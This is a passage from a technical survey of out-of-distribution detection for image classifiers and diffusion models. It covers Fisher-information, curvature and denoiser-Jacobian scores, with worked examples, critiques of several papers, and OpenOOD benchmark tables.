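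Abbas and colleagues report that replacing the median filter with one based on the maximum softmax probability gave worse results, so the gradients seem to carry information that the output probabilities don't. Testing whether they also carry information that the features don't would require running the same median filter on feature vectors.

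## Fisher information and curvature as measures of novelty

The subspace detectors of the previous section give every direction they keep the same weight. A detector can instead use the Fisher information matrix to weight each direction according to how strongly it affects the network's predictions on the training data. Even a short gradient is then evidence of novelty if it points in a direction where the gradients of familiar inputs have only small components.

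### Weighting a gradient by the Fisher matrix

For one input x, the Fisher information matrix of a classifier is

F(x) = Σₖ pₖ gₖgₖᵀ

where pₖ is the probability of class k and gₖ is the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the weights. The network's own probabilities weight the classes, so the matrix needs no true label. By the chain rule it also equals

F(x) = JᵀVJ, with V = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. V depends only on the output and shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches certainty.

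Averaging F(x) over the training inputs gives the matrix F. If the weights move by a small amount δ, the predictions on the training data change by about ½δᵀFδ, measured as an average KL divergence. To score a new input with gradient g, a detector computes

gᵀF⁻¹g

A higher value means a less familiar input, the reverse of most scores so far.

Suppose a network has two weights and four training gradients, (10, 0.1), (10, −0.1), (−10, 0.1) and (−10, −0.1). Their average outer product has 100 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A gradient's score is the sum of its squared components, each divided by the matching diagonal entry, so each training gradient scores 100/100 + 0.01/0.01 = 2. A new gradient of (5, 0) has length 5 and scores 25/100 = 0.25. A new gradient of (0, 0.5) is a tenth as long but scores 0.25/0.01 = 25. The training gradients have very small components for the second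 weight, so even a component of 0.5 is unusual.

In real networks F usually has eigenvalues at or near zero, so it has no usable inverse. Detectors therefore add a damping constant γ to its diagonal, which affects the ranking. With γ = 0.01 the two new gradients score 0.25 and 12.5. With γ = 1 both score 0.248, and with any larger value the longer gradient scores higher. Heavy damping therefore makes the Fisher score depend almost entirely on the gradient's norm.

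### The Laplace approximation

The same quantity has a Bayesian meaning. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and the Laplace approximation describes them by a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is

Σ = (M·F + I/ε²)⁻¹

where M is the number of training inputs, I is the identity matrix and ε is the assumed spread of the weights before training. To first order, moving the weights by δ changes the log-probability of a class by g · δ, so the variance of that log-probability across the Gaussian is gᵀΣg. When the training data outweigh the prior assumption, this is approximately gᵀF⁻¹g divided by M.

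In the example, suppose M is 100 and ε is very large. The standard deviation is then 0.01 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Across networks that fit the training data equally well, the log-probability would vary by 0.05 for the input with gradient (5, 0) and by 0.5, ten times as much, for the one with gradient (0, 0.5).

Strictly, the Laplace approximation uses the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, but F is used in its place. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) justify this substitution in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* by arguing that the first derivatives of the loss are close to zero at the end of training, and that in ReLU networks the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights are zero. The second claim is true only within a single layer. If two layers multiply an input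 x by weights a and b in turn, the output is abx, and its mixed derivative with respect to a and b is x. The substitution therefore depends on the network fitting its training labels closely.

### Making the matrix tractable

For a ResNet-18, the full matrix would have 125 trillion entries, as many as the gradient covariance matrix in the previous section. The approximation that takes the least compute keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and ignores how weights act together. If the training gradients are (4, 3) and (−4, −3), the diagonal entries are 16 and 9. A new gradient of (4, 3) then scores 2 and the perpendicular gradient (3, −4) scores 2.3, almost the same. With the full matrix and a damping of 0.01, the first scores about 1 and the second scores 2,500.

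The Kronecker-factored approximation treats each layer separately and replaces its part of F by a product of two smaller matrices, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the error signals. Applied to the last layer alone, it makes the score factorise:

score ≈ Tr(A⁻¹V) · zᵀB⁻¹z

A and B are the averages of V and zzᵀ over the training data. A needs damping because V is always singular. The right factor resembles the Mahalanobis distance but measures from the origin instead of from a class mean. The left factor measures output uncertainty. So a last-layer Fisher score again depends on the new input only through its features and probabilities, although it uses training statistics that GradNorm does not use.

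A low-rank approximation keeps the k largest eigenvalues λᵢ of F and their eigenvectors uᵢ. The damped score then becomes

(1/γ) · (‖g‖² − Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ) · (uᵢ · g)²)

The formula takes the squared length of the gradient and subtracts the part along directions already present in the training gradients. Leaving out the small eigenvalues raises the score slightly or not at all.

In *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, Sun (2026) derives an unbiased random estimator of the Fisher matrix that saves computation by using a single backward pass per batch.

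### SCOD

Sharma and colleagues based a detector called SCOD (Sketching Curvature for OoD Detection) on the low-rank formula. Its score is the expected change in the network's prediction when the weights vary according to the Laplace Gaussian, given by Tr(F(x)Σ).

1. Go through the training data once. For each input, backpropagate once per output and factor F(x) into LLᵀ.
2. Multiply each F(x) by random matrices and add up the results. The sum, called a sketch, is much smaller than F but preserves its leading directions.
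3. Recover the k largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors from the sketch.
4. For a new input, compute L and apply the low-rank formula, with the columns of L in place of g.

Sharma and colleagues set ε to 1 and omit the factor ½ from the KL expansion, which amounts to counting every training input twice. Their damping is therefore 1/(2M), or 0.00001 for 50,000 training images. At that value, the formula removes 99% of the squared gradient along a direction with eigenvalue 0.001. SCOD is then close to the classical PCA score from the previous section. The PCA score keeps the gradient's length, unlike the score that Seleznova and colleagues use.

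The sketch needs at least 6k + 4 numbers per weight. For a ResNet-18 with k = 100, that is about 27 GB in single precision, so the researchers also tried a version restricted to the last layers for large networks.

SCOD was tested on three regression and three classification tasks. One regression network was trained on data about red wines, with white wines as the unfamiliar inputs. Another was trained on images taken by an aircraft's wing camera on clear mornings, with images from other times of day and other weather as the unfamiliar inputs. SCOD's AUROC often matched or exceeded that of an ensemble of five separately trained networks. It improved as k increased, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

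The benefit is clearest in regression. A network that outputs only a number has no MSP or entropy, so the simple baseline there was a constant. For the usual squared-error loss, V is the identity matrix and F(x) is JᵀJ, so the score measures sensitivity alone.

In classification, the entropy of the output was a strong baseline. SCOD applied to a whole DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC above 90% but did worse than the entropy. Restricting SCOD to the last 15% of the layers improved the result. Sharma and colleagues suspect this is because the early layers compute generic features that suit most natural images. Huang and colleagues also got better results from later layers in their comparison for GradNorm, described earlier.

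Sharma and colleagues write that SCOD does not directly use the network's output uncertainty, but V depends on it. High confidence therefore lowers the score, just as it shrinks the input gradient at T = 1, so SCOD can miss an unfamiliar image that the network classifies with near certainty.

Some evidence also suggests that detection works better without the curvature weighting. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out of Distribution Detection* replaces the curvature in the Laplace covariance with the identity matrix, tunes the prior, and reports better detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It attributes the gain to poor alignment between typical feature vectors and the curvature that the Fisher matrix measures. With an identity matrix, the formula above reduces to the squared length of the gradient.

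### Fisher–Rao sensitivity

A simpler detector drops F⁻¹ and uses the trace of F(x), the sum of its diagonal entries. *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) finds that this trace tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs and shows that it connects feature magnitude with output uncertainty.

For the last layer, the connection follows from the same factorisation as GradNorm's. The squared length of the gradient of log pₖ is ‖z‖² · ‖eₖ − p‖², where eₖ is 1 for class k and 0 elsewhere, and averaging over the classes gives

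Tr F(x) = ‖z‖² · (1 − Σₖ pₖ²)

with ‖z‖ the L2 norm. The output factor is the same as ExGrad's, and it conflicts with the feature factor in the same way. For the cat photograph from the first section the factors are 10 and 0.0052, and for the fox they are 2.5 and 0.109. The products are 0.052 and 0.27. The fox correctly gets the higher score, but only because its output factor is 21 times as large, and the feature factor cancels part of that advantage.

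Nguyen and colleagues also see limits in the product and replace it with a sum. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the sum has three terms: the output uncertainty, the size of the features inside a subspace that separates the known classes, and their size outside it. The weights equalise how much each term varies on familiar data. The summary also reports that, for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the plain trace had a lower AUROC than the energy score on all four unfamiliar datasets, including iNaturalist (96.9% against 97.9%) and SUN (88.6% against 90.6%). The sum reached 98.8% on iNaturalist and 93.4% on SUN. These secondhand figures are consistent with the algebra.

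*Igeood* (2022) uses the same geometry to measure distance instead of sensitivity. The distance is the length of the shortest path between probability distributions, which are either the softmax outputs or the densities of the features.

### Does curvature rise with novelty?

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the assumption behind these methods by estimating the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest curvature in any direction, and the trace reflects average curvature. They used ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

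Familiar data had the lowest curvature in every case. On CIFAR-10 the largest eigenvalue was 203 for familiar images, 1,228 for near-OOD images and 3,417 for far-OOD images. Park, Jung and colleagues conclude that curvature grows with distance from the training data.

The second half of that conclusion depends on the measure. On CIFAR-100 the largest eigenvalue rose from 317 to 682 and then to 2,348, but the trace rose from 10,578 to 25,447 and then only to 26,034. A dataset's trace is the average of its images' traces, but its largest eigenvalue also grows when many images curve the loss in the same direction, as they might if the network confused all of them with the same few classes. A detector that scores one image at a time cannot use that effect.

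### The feature Hessian

Computing a weight Hessian for every image would take too long, so their detector, FOLD, uses the Hessian with respect to the features. For a label y, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −f_y + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Its first derivative with respect to the logits is p − e_y. The label contributes only a constant to this, so differentiating again leaves the derivatives of p. These are pₖ(1 − pₖ) on the diagonal and −pⱼpₖ elsewhere, which is the matrix V. Since the logits are a linear function of the features, f = Wᵀz + b, the Hessian with respect to the features is

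∇²L = W V Wᵀ

The label has dropped out. The energy score, which FOLD differentiates, has the same Hessian.

FOLD's score is the trace of this matrix, and a higher trace means a less familiar image. If wₖ is the column of W that belongs to class k, the trace equals

½ Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼpₖ ‖wⱼ − wₖ‖²

This formula depends on the image only through the predicted class probabilities. In the animal classifier, the squared distance between every pair of class vectors is 18, so the trace is 9 · (1 − Σpₖ²), which is 0.047 for the cat and 0.98 for the fox. When classes are equally spaced, raw curvature ranks images exactly as the sum of squared probabilities does.

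The class vectors can add information when some classes resemble each other. An image whose predicted probability is split evenly between two classes scores 1 if the squared distance between their class vectors is 4, and 4.5 if it is 18. A dog photograph that is ambiguous between two breeds thus gets a lower novelty score than an image split between "dog" and "truck". The experiments suggest that this matters mainly for datasets with many classes. Replacing the Hessian with respect to the logits by the Hessian with respect to the features left the AUROC at 92.5% on CIFAR-10, but raised it from 81.3% to 81.9% on CIFAR-100, from 86.4% to 88.7% on the 200-class subset and from 84.1% to 85.7% on full ImageNet.

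The measurements also allow a test of the weight Hessian, which is approximately JᵀVJ. The feature Hessian has the fixed matrix W in place of J. If unfamiliar images had steeper Jacobians as well as less certain outputs, the trace of the weight Hessian should rise more than that of the feature Hessian. The table shows how many times larger the trace was for near-OOD images than for familiar ones.

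| Familiar data | Hessian over all weights | Feature Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The ratios are nearly the same. For far-OOD images on ImageNet, both are 2.3. Output uncertainty alone can therefore explain the average rise in curvature. These are averages over whole datasets, so they don't show whether curvature separates individual images with the same confidence.

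The paper's theorem also concerns confidence. It assumes two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, and models unfamiliar data by rotating the class means and scaling them by c. Under these assumptions, unfamiliar inputs have a larger expected trace if their average logit is no further from the decision boundary than that of familiar inputs. With c = 2 and no rotation, the classifier is more confident on the unfamiliar inputs than on the familiar ones and their curvature is lower, so FOLD would rank them as more familiar. Park, Jung and colleagues describe the theorem as intuition, not a guarantee.

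### Normalisation and self-tuning

Long feature vectors produce large logits, a saturated softmax and almost no curvature. FOLD therefore shortens the features before it computes the probabilities:

z̃ = z / ‖z‖^α

Setting α = 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, and α = 1 gives every vector length 1. If the last layer has no biases, this scaling is the same as giving each image its own temperature, ‖z‖^α.

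In the animal classifier, a dim photograph of a cat might have the features (1.5, 0.3, 0), and a strange image that strongly activates two classes might have (9, 7.5, 0). Without normalisation the cat scores 0.65 and the strange image 0.20, which is the wrong order. With full normalisation (α = 1) they score 2.1 and 4.8. But full normalisation also gives the fox and the original cat photograph identical scores, because their feature vectors differ only in length.

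Strong normalisation worked best on CIFAR-10. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, however, α = 1 lowered FOLD's AUROC from 87.8% to 62.2%, while a mild setting raised it to 88.7%.

The normalisation also works with other scores. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in per cent for the MSP and FOLD, without normalisation and with α between 0 and 1.

| Familiar data | Score | Without normalisation | With partial normalisation |
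|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 89.8 / 37.2 | 91.9 / 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | FOLD | 89.7 / 51.4 | 92.4 / 29.2 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | MSP | 87.4 / 43.2 | 88.3 / 40.6 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | FOLD | 87.8 / 44.1 | 88.7 / 40.2 |

Without normalisation, curvature was no better than the MSP on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points of AUROC better on the ImageNet subset. Normalisation improved both scores, and the gap between them stayed at half a point or less. Most of FOLD's gain seems to come from rescaling the features.

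Across the four benchmarks, FOLD had an average AUROC of 87.2%, compared with 86.3% for ReAct and 86.2% for the nearest-neighbour detector. The paper's main reported gains, 1.63 points of AUROC and 2.30 points of FPR95, come from a version that also uses ReAct's clipping of large activations. FOLD takes about as long as a forward pass, an advantage over the nearest-neighbour detector and SCOD.

For these results Park, Jung and colleagues chose α on a validation set of unfamiliar images. Its classes do not appear in the test images, but the images come from TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply test sets. A second version, AutoFOLD, needs only familiar images:

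1. Take held-out familiar images and compute their logits.
2. Copy each image's logits and set the one for its true class to minus infinity, as if the network had never learned that class.
3. Choose the α that best separates the original images from the masked copies.

On CIFAR-10 this gave the same result as the tuned version. On CIFAR-100 the average AUROC fell from 81.9% to 79.8%, and with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data it fell from 78.1% to 71.0%, well below the MSP's 78.5%. One possible reason is that masking changes the logits but not the features, so each masked copy has a feature vector exactly as long as the original's. Real unfamiliar images often have shorter ones, so the procedure can't use the masked copies to set how much length information to keep. Averaged over the four benchmarks, AutoFOLD's AUROC was 86.2%, the same as the nearest-neighbour detector's.

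## Sensitivity scores for generative and diffusion models

The detectors described so far start from a classifier, which learns only to tell known classes apart. A generative model learns to produce new examples like its training data and needs no labels. Many generative models also estimate the probability density of an input, called its likelihood, which seems usable directly as a detection score.

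### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that likelihood can fail badly as a score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Image models trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues cite averages of 3.46 bits per pixel value for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for house numbers under the same model. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, and the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of an image. They reproduced the effect with Glow, a model that turns random numbers into images through invertible steps, and found it in a diffusion model too.

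A density is a probability divided by a volume, and simple images take up very little volume. Dauncey and colleagues calculate that all of MNIST fits into a set of simple images whose volume is 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the space of possible images. If a model gave this set a total probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the average density inside it would still be 10¹⁰⁰. An image can therefore have an enormous likelihood even though the model almost never generates anything like it.

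The likelihood also depends on how the image is encoded. For twenty CIFAR-10 images, switching from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and brightness changed the likelihood by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per value. That range is wider than the 1.07-bit gap between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers.

One fix, the typicality test, flags an input if its log-likelihood is far above or below the average for familiar data. It still misses unfamiliar inputs with ordinary likelihoods. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends an earlier proof that nearly every single-number score has this weakness. This fits the point made for GradPCA that no detector works against every unfamiliar distribution. The practical question is therefore which kinds of unfamiliar data a given score misses.

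### Gradients of the log-likelihood

Dauncey and colleagues use the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's weights, which they expect to be larger for unfamiliar inputs. Changing the input's encoding doesn't affect this gradient, because it only adds a term to the log-likelihood that doesn't depend on the weights.

An invented model shows how the gradient can catch an input that the likelihood misses. It treats the 3,072 pixel values as independent Gaussians with mean zero and one shared standard deviation s, its only weight. The gradient with respect to log s is

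Σᵢ xᵢ²/s² − 3,072

On familiar images, this gradient averages zero, with a standard deviation of 78. An image of all zeros, which is a uniform grey, has the highest density of any image. Its gradient is −3,072, which is 39 standard deviations below the average. The Fisher score from the previous section divides the squared gradient by the Fisher information, here 6,144. It averages 1 for familiar images and is 1,536 for the grey one.

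In this model the gradient is −2 times the amount by which the log-likelihood exceeds its average, so the score is equivalent to the typicality test. Any extra information must come from the other weights of a larger model.

Training drives only the average gradient to zero, so individual familiar images can still have large gradients, as the standard deviation of 78 illustrates. This weakens the argument of Dauncey and colleagues that training flattens the log-likelihood at the training points and so leaves small gradients there. A detector therefore has to learn which gradient sizes are normal.

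Dauncey and colleagues' detector computes the squared L2 norm of the gradient separately for each layer, because a few layers can dominate the norm of the whole network. Glow has 1,353 layers and their diffusion model has 276. The detector then estimates the joint density of these norms on familiar data and flags inputs with an unusual combination of norms. They present this as an approximation to the Fisher score and justify it by the large diagonal entries they found in the Fisher matrix.

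The method has no settings to tune and reportedly beat the typicality test for most pairings of models and datasets. Some of the paper's plots of individual layers add up the gradients of five images before taking the norm, which probably exaggerates how well a single image can be classified as familiar or unfamiliar. Adding five gradients multiplies the squared norm by about 5 for familiar images, whose gradients average zero, but by up to 25 for unfamiliar images if their gradients share a direction.

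### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, trace the paradox to the local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the model's images vary around a point. When this number is small, a model can assign a high density to a simple unfamiliar image but very little probability to the region around it.

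Suppose an image has only two pixels. The density is 1 everywhere near a familiar image. Near an unfamiliar one it is 10, but only within a strip 0.0001 wide. A square with sides of 0.1 centered on the familiar image then contains a probability of 0.01. The same square centered on the unfamiliar image contains only 0.0001, a hundredth as much, even though the density there is ten times higher.

A generator G turns a list of random numbers u into an image. Each singular value of its Jacobian ∂G/∂u measures how far the image moves when u changes in one direction. The local dimension is the number of singular values that are not close to zero, which is 1 in the strip.

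Kamkari and colleagues' detector sets one threshold for the likelihood and one for the dimension, and it treats a high likelihood as evidence that an input is familiar only if the dimension is also high. It clearly outperformed the likelihood alone. However, the estimator they used for diffusion models gives very different dimensions from established estimators. They suggest that the detector works anyway because it only needs to rank images by dimension.

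### What the denoiser's Jacobian measures

A diffusion model is trained by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x, giving y = x + σz, and teaching a network D, the denoiser, to recover x from y with the smallest squared error. The best possible output is the average of all clean images that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability given y.

The weight of a clean image x is proportional to p(x) · exp(−‖y − x‖² / 2σ²). When y moves, the logarithm of this weight, after normalisation, changes at the rate (x − D(y))/σ². Differentiating the weighted average therefore gives

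∂D/∂y = (1/σ²) · E[x (x − D(y))ᵀ | y]

The expectation on the right is the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, so

Cov(x | y) = σ² · ∂D/∂y

The Jacobian of an ideal denoiser measures how uncertain the clean image is. If many different clean images could have produced the noisy image y, a small change in y shifts their relative probabilities and changes the denoiser's output a lot.

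A one-pixel example shows when this helps. Suppose the pixel is −1 or 1 with equal probability in familiar data and 0 in unfamiliar data. The ideal denoiser is D(y) = tanh(y/σ²), and the variance of the clean value given y is 1 − D(y)². The table gives averages over the noise.

| Noise σ | Clean value | Squared error of the denoiser | Variance from the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Familiar (−1 or 1) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
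| 0.5 | Unfamiliar (0) | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Familiar (−1 or 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Unfamiliar (0) | 0.17 | 0.83 |

With little noise, the error and the variance are both higher for the unfamiliar value. With a lot of noise, the denoiser cannot distinguish −1 from 1 and outputs a value close to 0, which happens to be right for the unfamiliar value. The error is then lower for the unfamiliar value, while the variance is still slightly higher.

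The variance fails for other unfamiliar values. If the clean value is 3 and σ is 0.5, the denoiser assigns almost all the probability to 1, so the variance is close to zero, lower than for familiar values, even though the squared error is 4.

Simple unfamiliar images may cause a similar problem if their intrinsic dimension is low. At low noise, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are close to 1 in directions in which clean images vary and close to 0 in the others, so their sum approximates the local dimension. The total spread for these simple images should therefore be smaller than for familiar images.

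### EigenScore

In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) use only the largest eigenvalues of the covariance, which they expect to be larger for unfamiliar images.

1. Add noise to the image at one of several noise levels.
2. Start from three random directions v. Replace each with (D(y + cv) − D(y − cv)) / 2c for a small c, which approximates the Jacobian times v without backpropagation.
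3. Make the three directions perpendicular and repeat until they settle on the leading eigenvectors. The eigenvalue for a direction is σ² times the length of its last update.
4. Add up the eigenvalues and repeat with 20 noise samples.
5. Standardise the result for each noise level using training images, and add up the levels. A higher total means a less familiar image.

The theoretical argument for the method has a gap. Shoushtari and colleagues start from an identity that expresses the KL divergence between familiar and unfamiliar data through the errors of two ideal denoisers, one for each distribution. They conclude that the familiar denoiser makes larger errors on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. This doesn't follow, because the identity compares two denoisers on the same images, while a detector compares one denoiser's errors on two sets of images. They also treat the error as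 equal to the average variance, which is true only for familiar data, as the table shows.

One lemma states that the covariance approaches σ² times the identity matrix as the noise grows. This cannot be right, because pixel values have a limited range, so their variance is bounded. In the one-pixel example it never exceeds 1. The correct limit is the covariance of the training data. This is the same for every image, so the conclusion that very noisy versions are useless for detection still holds.

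EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 86.9% over twelve pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The best diffusion-based competitor, DDPM-OOD, averaged 81.7%. However, Shoushtari and colleagues chose EigenScore's noise levels separately for each pairing, using 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar validation images. With the same five noise levels for all pairings, EigenScore's average fell to 83.4%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CelebA as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC fell from 70.0% to 44.8%.

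The benefit of using eigenvalues was clearer. Under the fixed settings, the denoising error alone averaged 65.2%, compared with 84.0% for the largest eigenvalue alone, which did slightly better than the top three.

EigenScore also did worse on the dataset that is usually easier to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and fixed settings, its AUROC was 86.9% for CIFAR-100 images but only 77.8% for images of house numbers, which look much less like the training images.

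### DUO

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) gives the comparison that the EigenScore argument lacks. For a denoiser trained on familiar images, the average error on unfamiliar images minus the average error on familiar images is the sum of two terms. The first is the extra error from training on the wrong data, which is never negative. The second is the average error of an ideal denoiser for the unfamiliar images minus that of an ideal denoiser for the familiar images, which is negative when the unfamiliar images are simpler.

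They estimated both terms for house numbers with diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a separate house-number model for comparison. The extra error offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage from simplicity. Judged by denoising error, most house numbers therefore looked more familiar than the training data, with AUROCs of 14.8% and 12.2%.

The same simplicity weakens the Jacobian at the denoiser's output. For house numbers, the output sensitivity was about equal to that of familiar images or below it. In the decoder, the second half of the network, it was higher than for familiar images. DUO therefore measures sensitivity at a decoder layer and combines it with the denoising error:

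1. Add noise to the image and record the activations φ of the chosen layer.
2. Nudge the noisy image by ±0.1 along each of 32 random directions of unit length, and compute (φ(y + 0.1v) − φ(y − 0.1v)) / 0.2 for each.
3. Add up the three largest eigenvalues of the 32 × 32 matrix of inner products between these responses. This estimates how strongly the layer reacts in its most sensitive directions.
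4. Repeat at three noise levels, and compute the denoising error at five.
5. Standardise both results on familiar images and return γ · error + (1 − γ) · sensitivity. A higher value means a less familiar image.

Javid and colleagues choose the layer, the noise levels and the weight γ using only familiar data. They rotate or flip held-out familiar images and pick the layer whose sensitivity best separates these copies from the originals. They keep the noise levels at which the sensitivity varies least between familiar images. They also use the rotated and flipped copies to set γ, which ranged from 0.21 for CIFAR-10 to 0.51 for CelebA.

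Javid and colleagues' main theorem generalises the one-pixel example to familiar data on two parallel sheets, with the unfamiliar data halfway between them. The covariance identity holds only for the output of an ideal denoiser, so it doesn't apply to the decoder layer. Javid and colleagues show that an inner layer can retain a signal that the output loses, but acknowledge that their analysis cannot determine which layer to use in a trained network.

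Across the same twelve pairings, DUO averaged 89.7%, against 83.8% for the same paper's rerun of EigenScore with default settings. The denoising error alone averaged 70.4% and the sensitivity alone 85.6%, so most of the performance comes from the sensitivity. The next table gives the near-OOD AUROC in per cent. DiffPath is a detector based on how an image changes along the diffusion process.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | EigenScore, original | EigenScore, rerun | DUO | DiffPath |
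|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 97.3 | 89.9 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 88.8 | 75.5 | 85.5 | 99.5 |
| Average | 84.9 | 79.4 | 83.5 | 75.4 |

DUO's four-point lead over the rerun comes almost entirely from TinyImageNet, and the detectors are practically tied on the two CIFAR pairings. With 500 test images in each group, the sampling error of an AUROC near 65% is about 1.7 points, which is more than the difference between the two detectors there. The original EigenScore figures are higher than DUO's on average, probably because of the tuning on unfamiliar images.

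TinyImageNet may also be a poor test of near-OOD detection. DiffPath separates it almost perfectly from both CIFAR sets but performs at about chance when distinguishing the two CIFAR sets from each other. The TinyImageNet images had to be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so a detector could be picking up traces of the resizing instead of new kinds of object.

### Compute and data requirements

Javid and colleagues timed the detectors on a single image with an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. EigenScore ran the diffusion network 7,000 times and took 9.48 seconds. DUO took 0.28 seconds and ran the network 197 times, with 64 runs at each of three noise levels and five for the denoising error. The MSP needs only one pass through a classifier. Running the 64 nudged copies in parallel reduces the delay but takes memory, so Javid and colleagues used only 8 directions for images of 256 by 256 pixels.

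These methods need a generative model trained on the familiar data, which is the larger obstacle for the owner of a classifier. Someone who has downloaded a classifier may not have its training images, or may have too few of them to train a diffusion model. Javid and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest adapting large, general-purpose diffusion models instead. The extra model also doesn't guarantee better detection. In the classifier experiments described earlier, MSP had about the same AUROC as DUO with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, and a much higher AUROC when the datasets were swapped.

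A generative model doesn't need labels, so it can be used when there is no classifier. But it has no information about the classifier's task, so it can flag a dog photograph with unusual colours that the classifier would label correctly, and it can't predict whether the classifier will make a mistake.

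## Results on near- and far-distribution benchmarks

The results in the earlier sections come from different networks, out-of-distribution datasets and tuning procedures, so they are weak evidence of which detector is best. For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 methods on the same networks and images. They left out generative detectors like those in the previous section because, they said, these had not yet scaled to datasets as large as ImageNet and generally performed worse than classifier-based detectors.

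### The four benchmarks

| Familiar data | Network | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, house numbers, Textures, Places |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, house numbers, Textures, Places |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

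ImageNet-1K is the full set of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset that needs less computation. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. OpenImage-O contains general photographs. Each near-OOD group includes a set from the same source as the familiar data, which keeps differences in image style small. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of the Tiny Images collection.

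Zhang and colleagues also separate tuning from testing. Several earlier papers, including the original ODIN paper, chose their settings on images from the test datasets. OpenOOD instead tunes on separate OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test sets, and gives each detector the settings with the highest AUROC on these images. For CIFAR they are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes, and for ImageNet they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The tuning images therefore resemble near-OOD data for CIFAR but far-OOD data for ImageNet, so detectors with adjustable settings may be at a disadvantage on ImageNet's near-OOD images.

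*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD sets as differing from the familiar data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as also showing an obvious change of domain. Version 1.5 keeps this distinction for CIFAR, where near-OOD images show objects and far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes. For ImageNet, it groups the sets by how hard existing detectors found them. The 2022 far-OOD sets for ImageNet were Textures, MNIST and house numbers. iNaturalist and OpenImage-O were not among them but count as far-OOD in version 1.5, so "near-OOD on ImageNet" can mean different images in different papers.

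### ODIN and GradNorm against simpler scores

The table gives AUROC in per cent, first for near-OOD images and then for far-OOD images. The nearest-neighbour detector, ReAct, ASH and VIM all use the feature vector. ASH deletes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. VIM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

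| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 / 57.6 | 70.1 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 84.3 | 73.0 / 90.3 |
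| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
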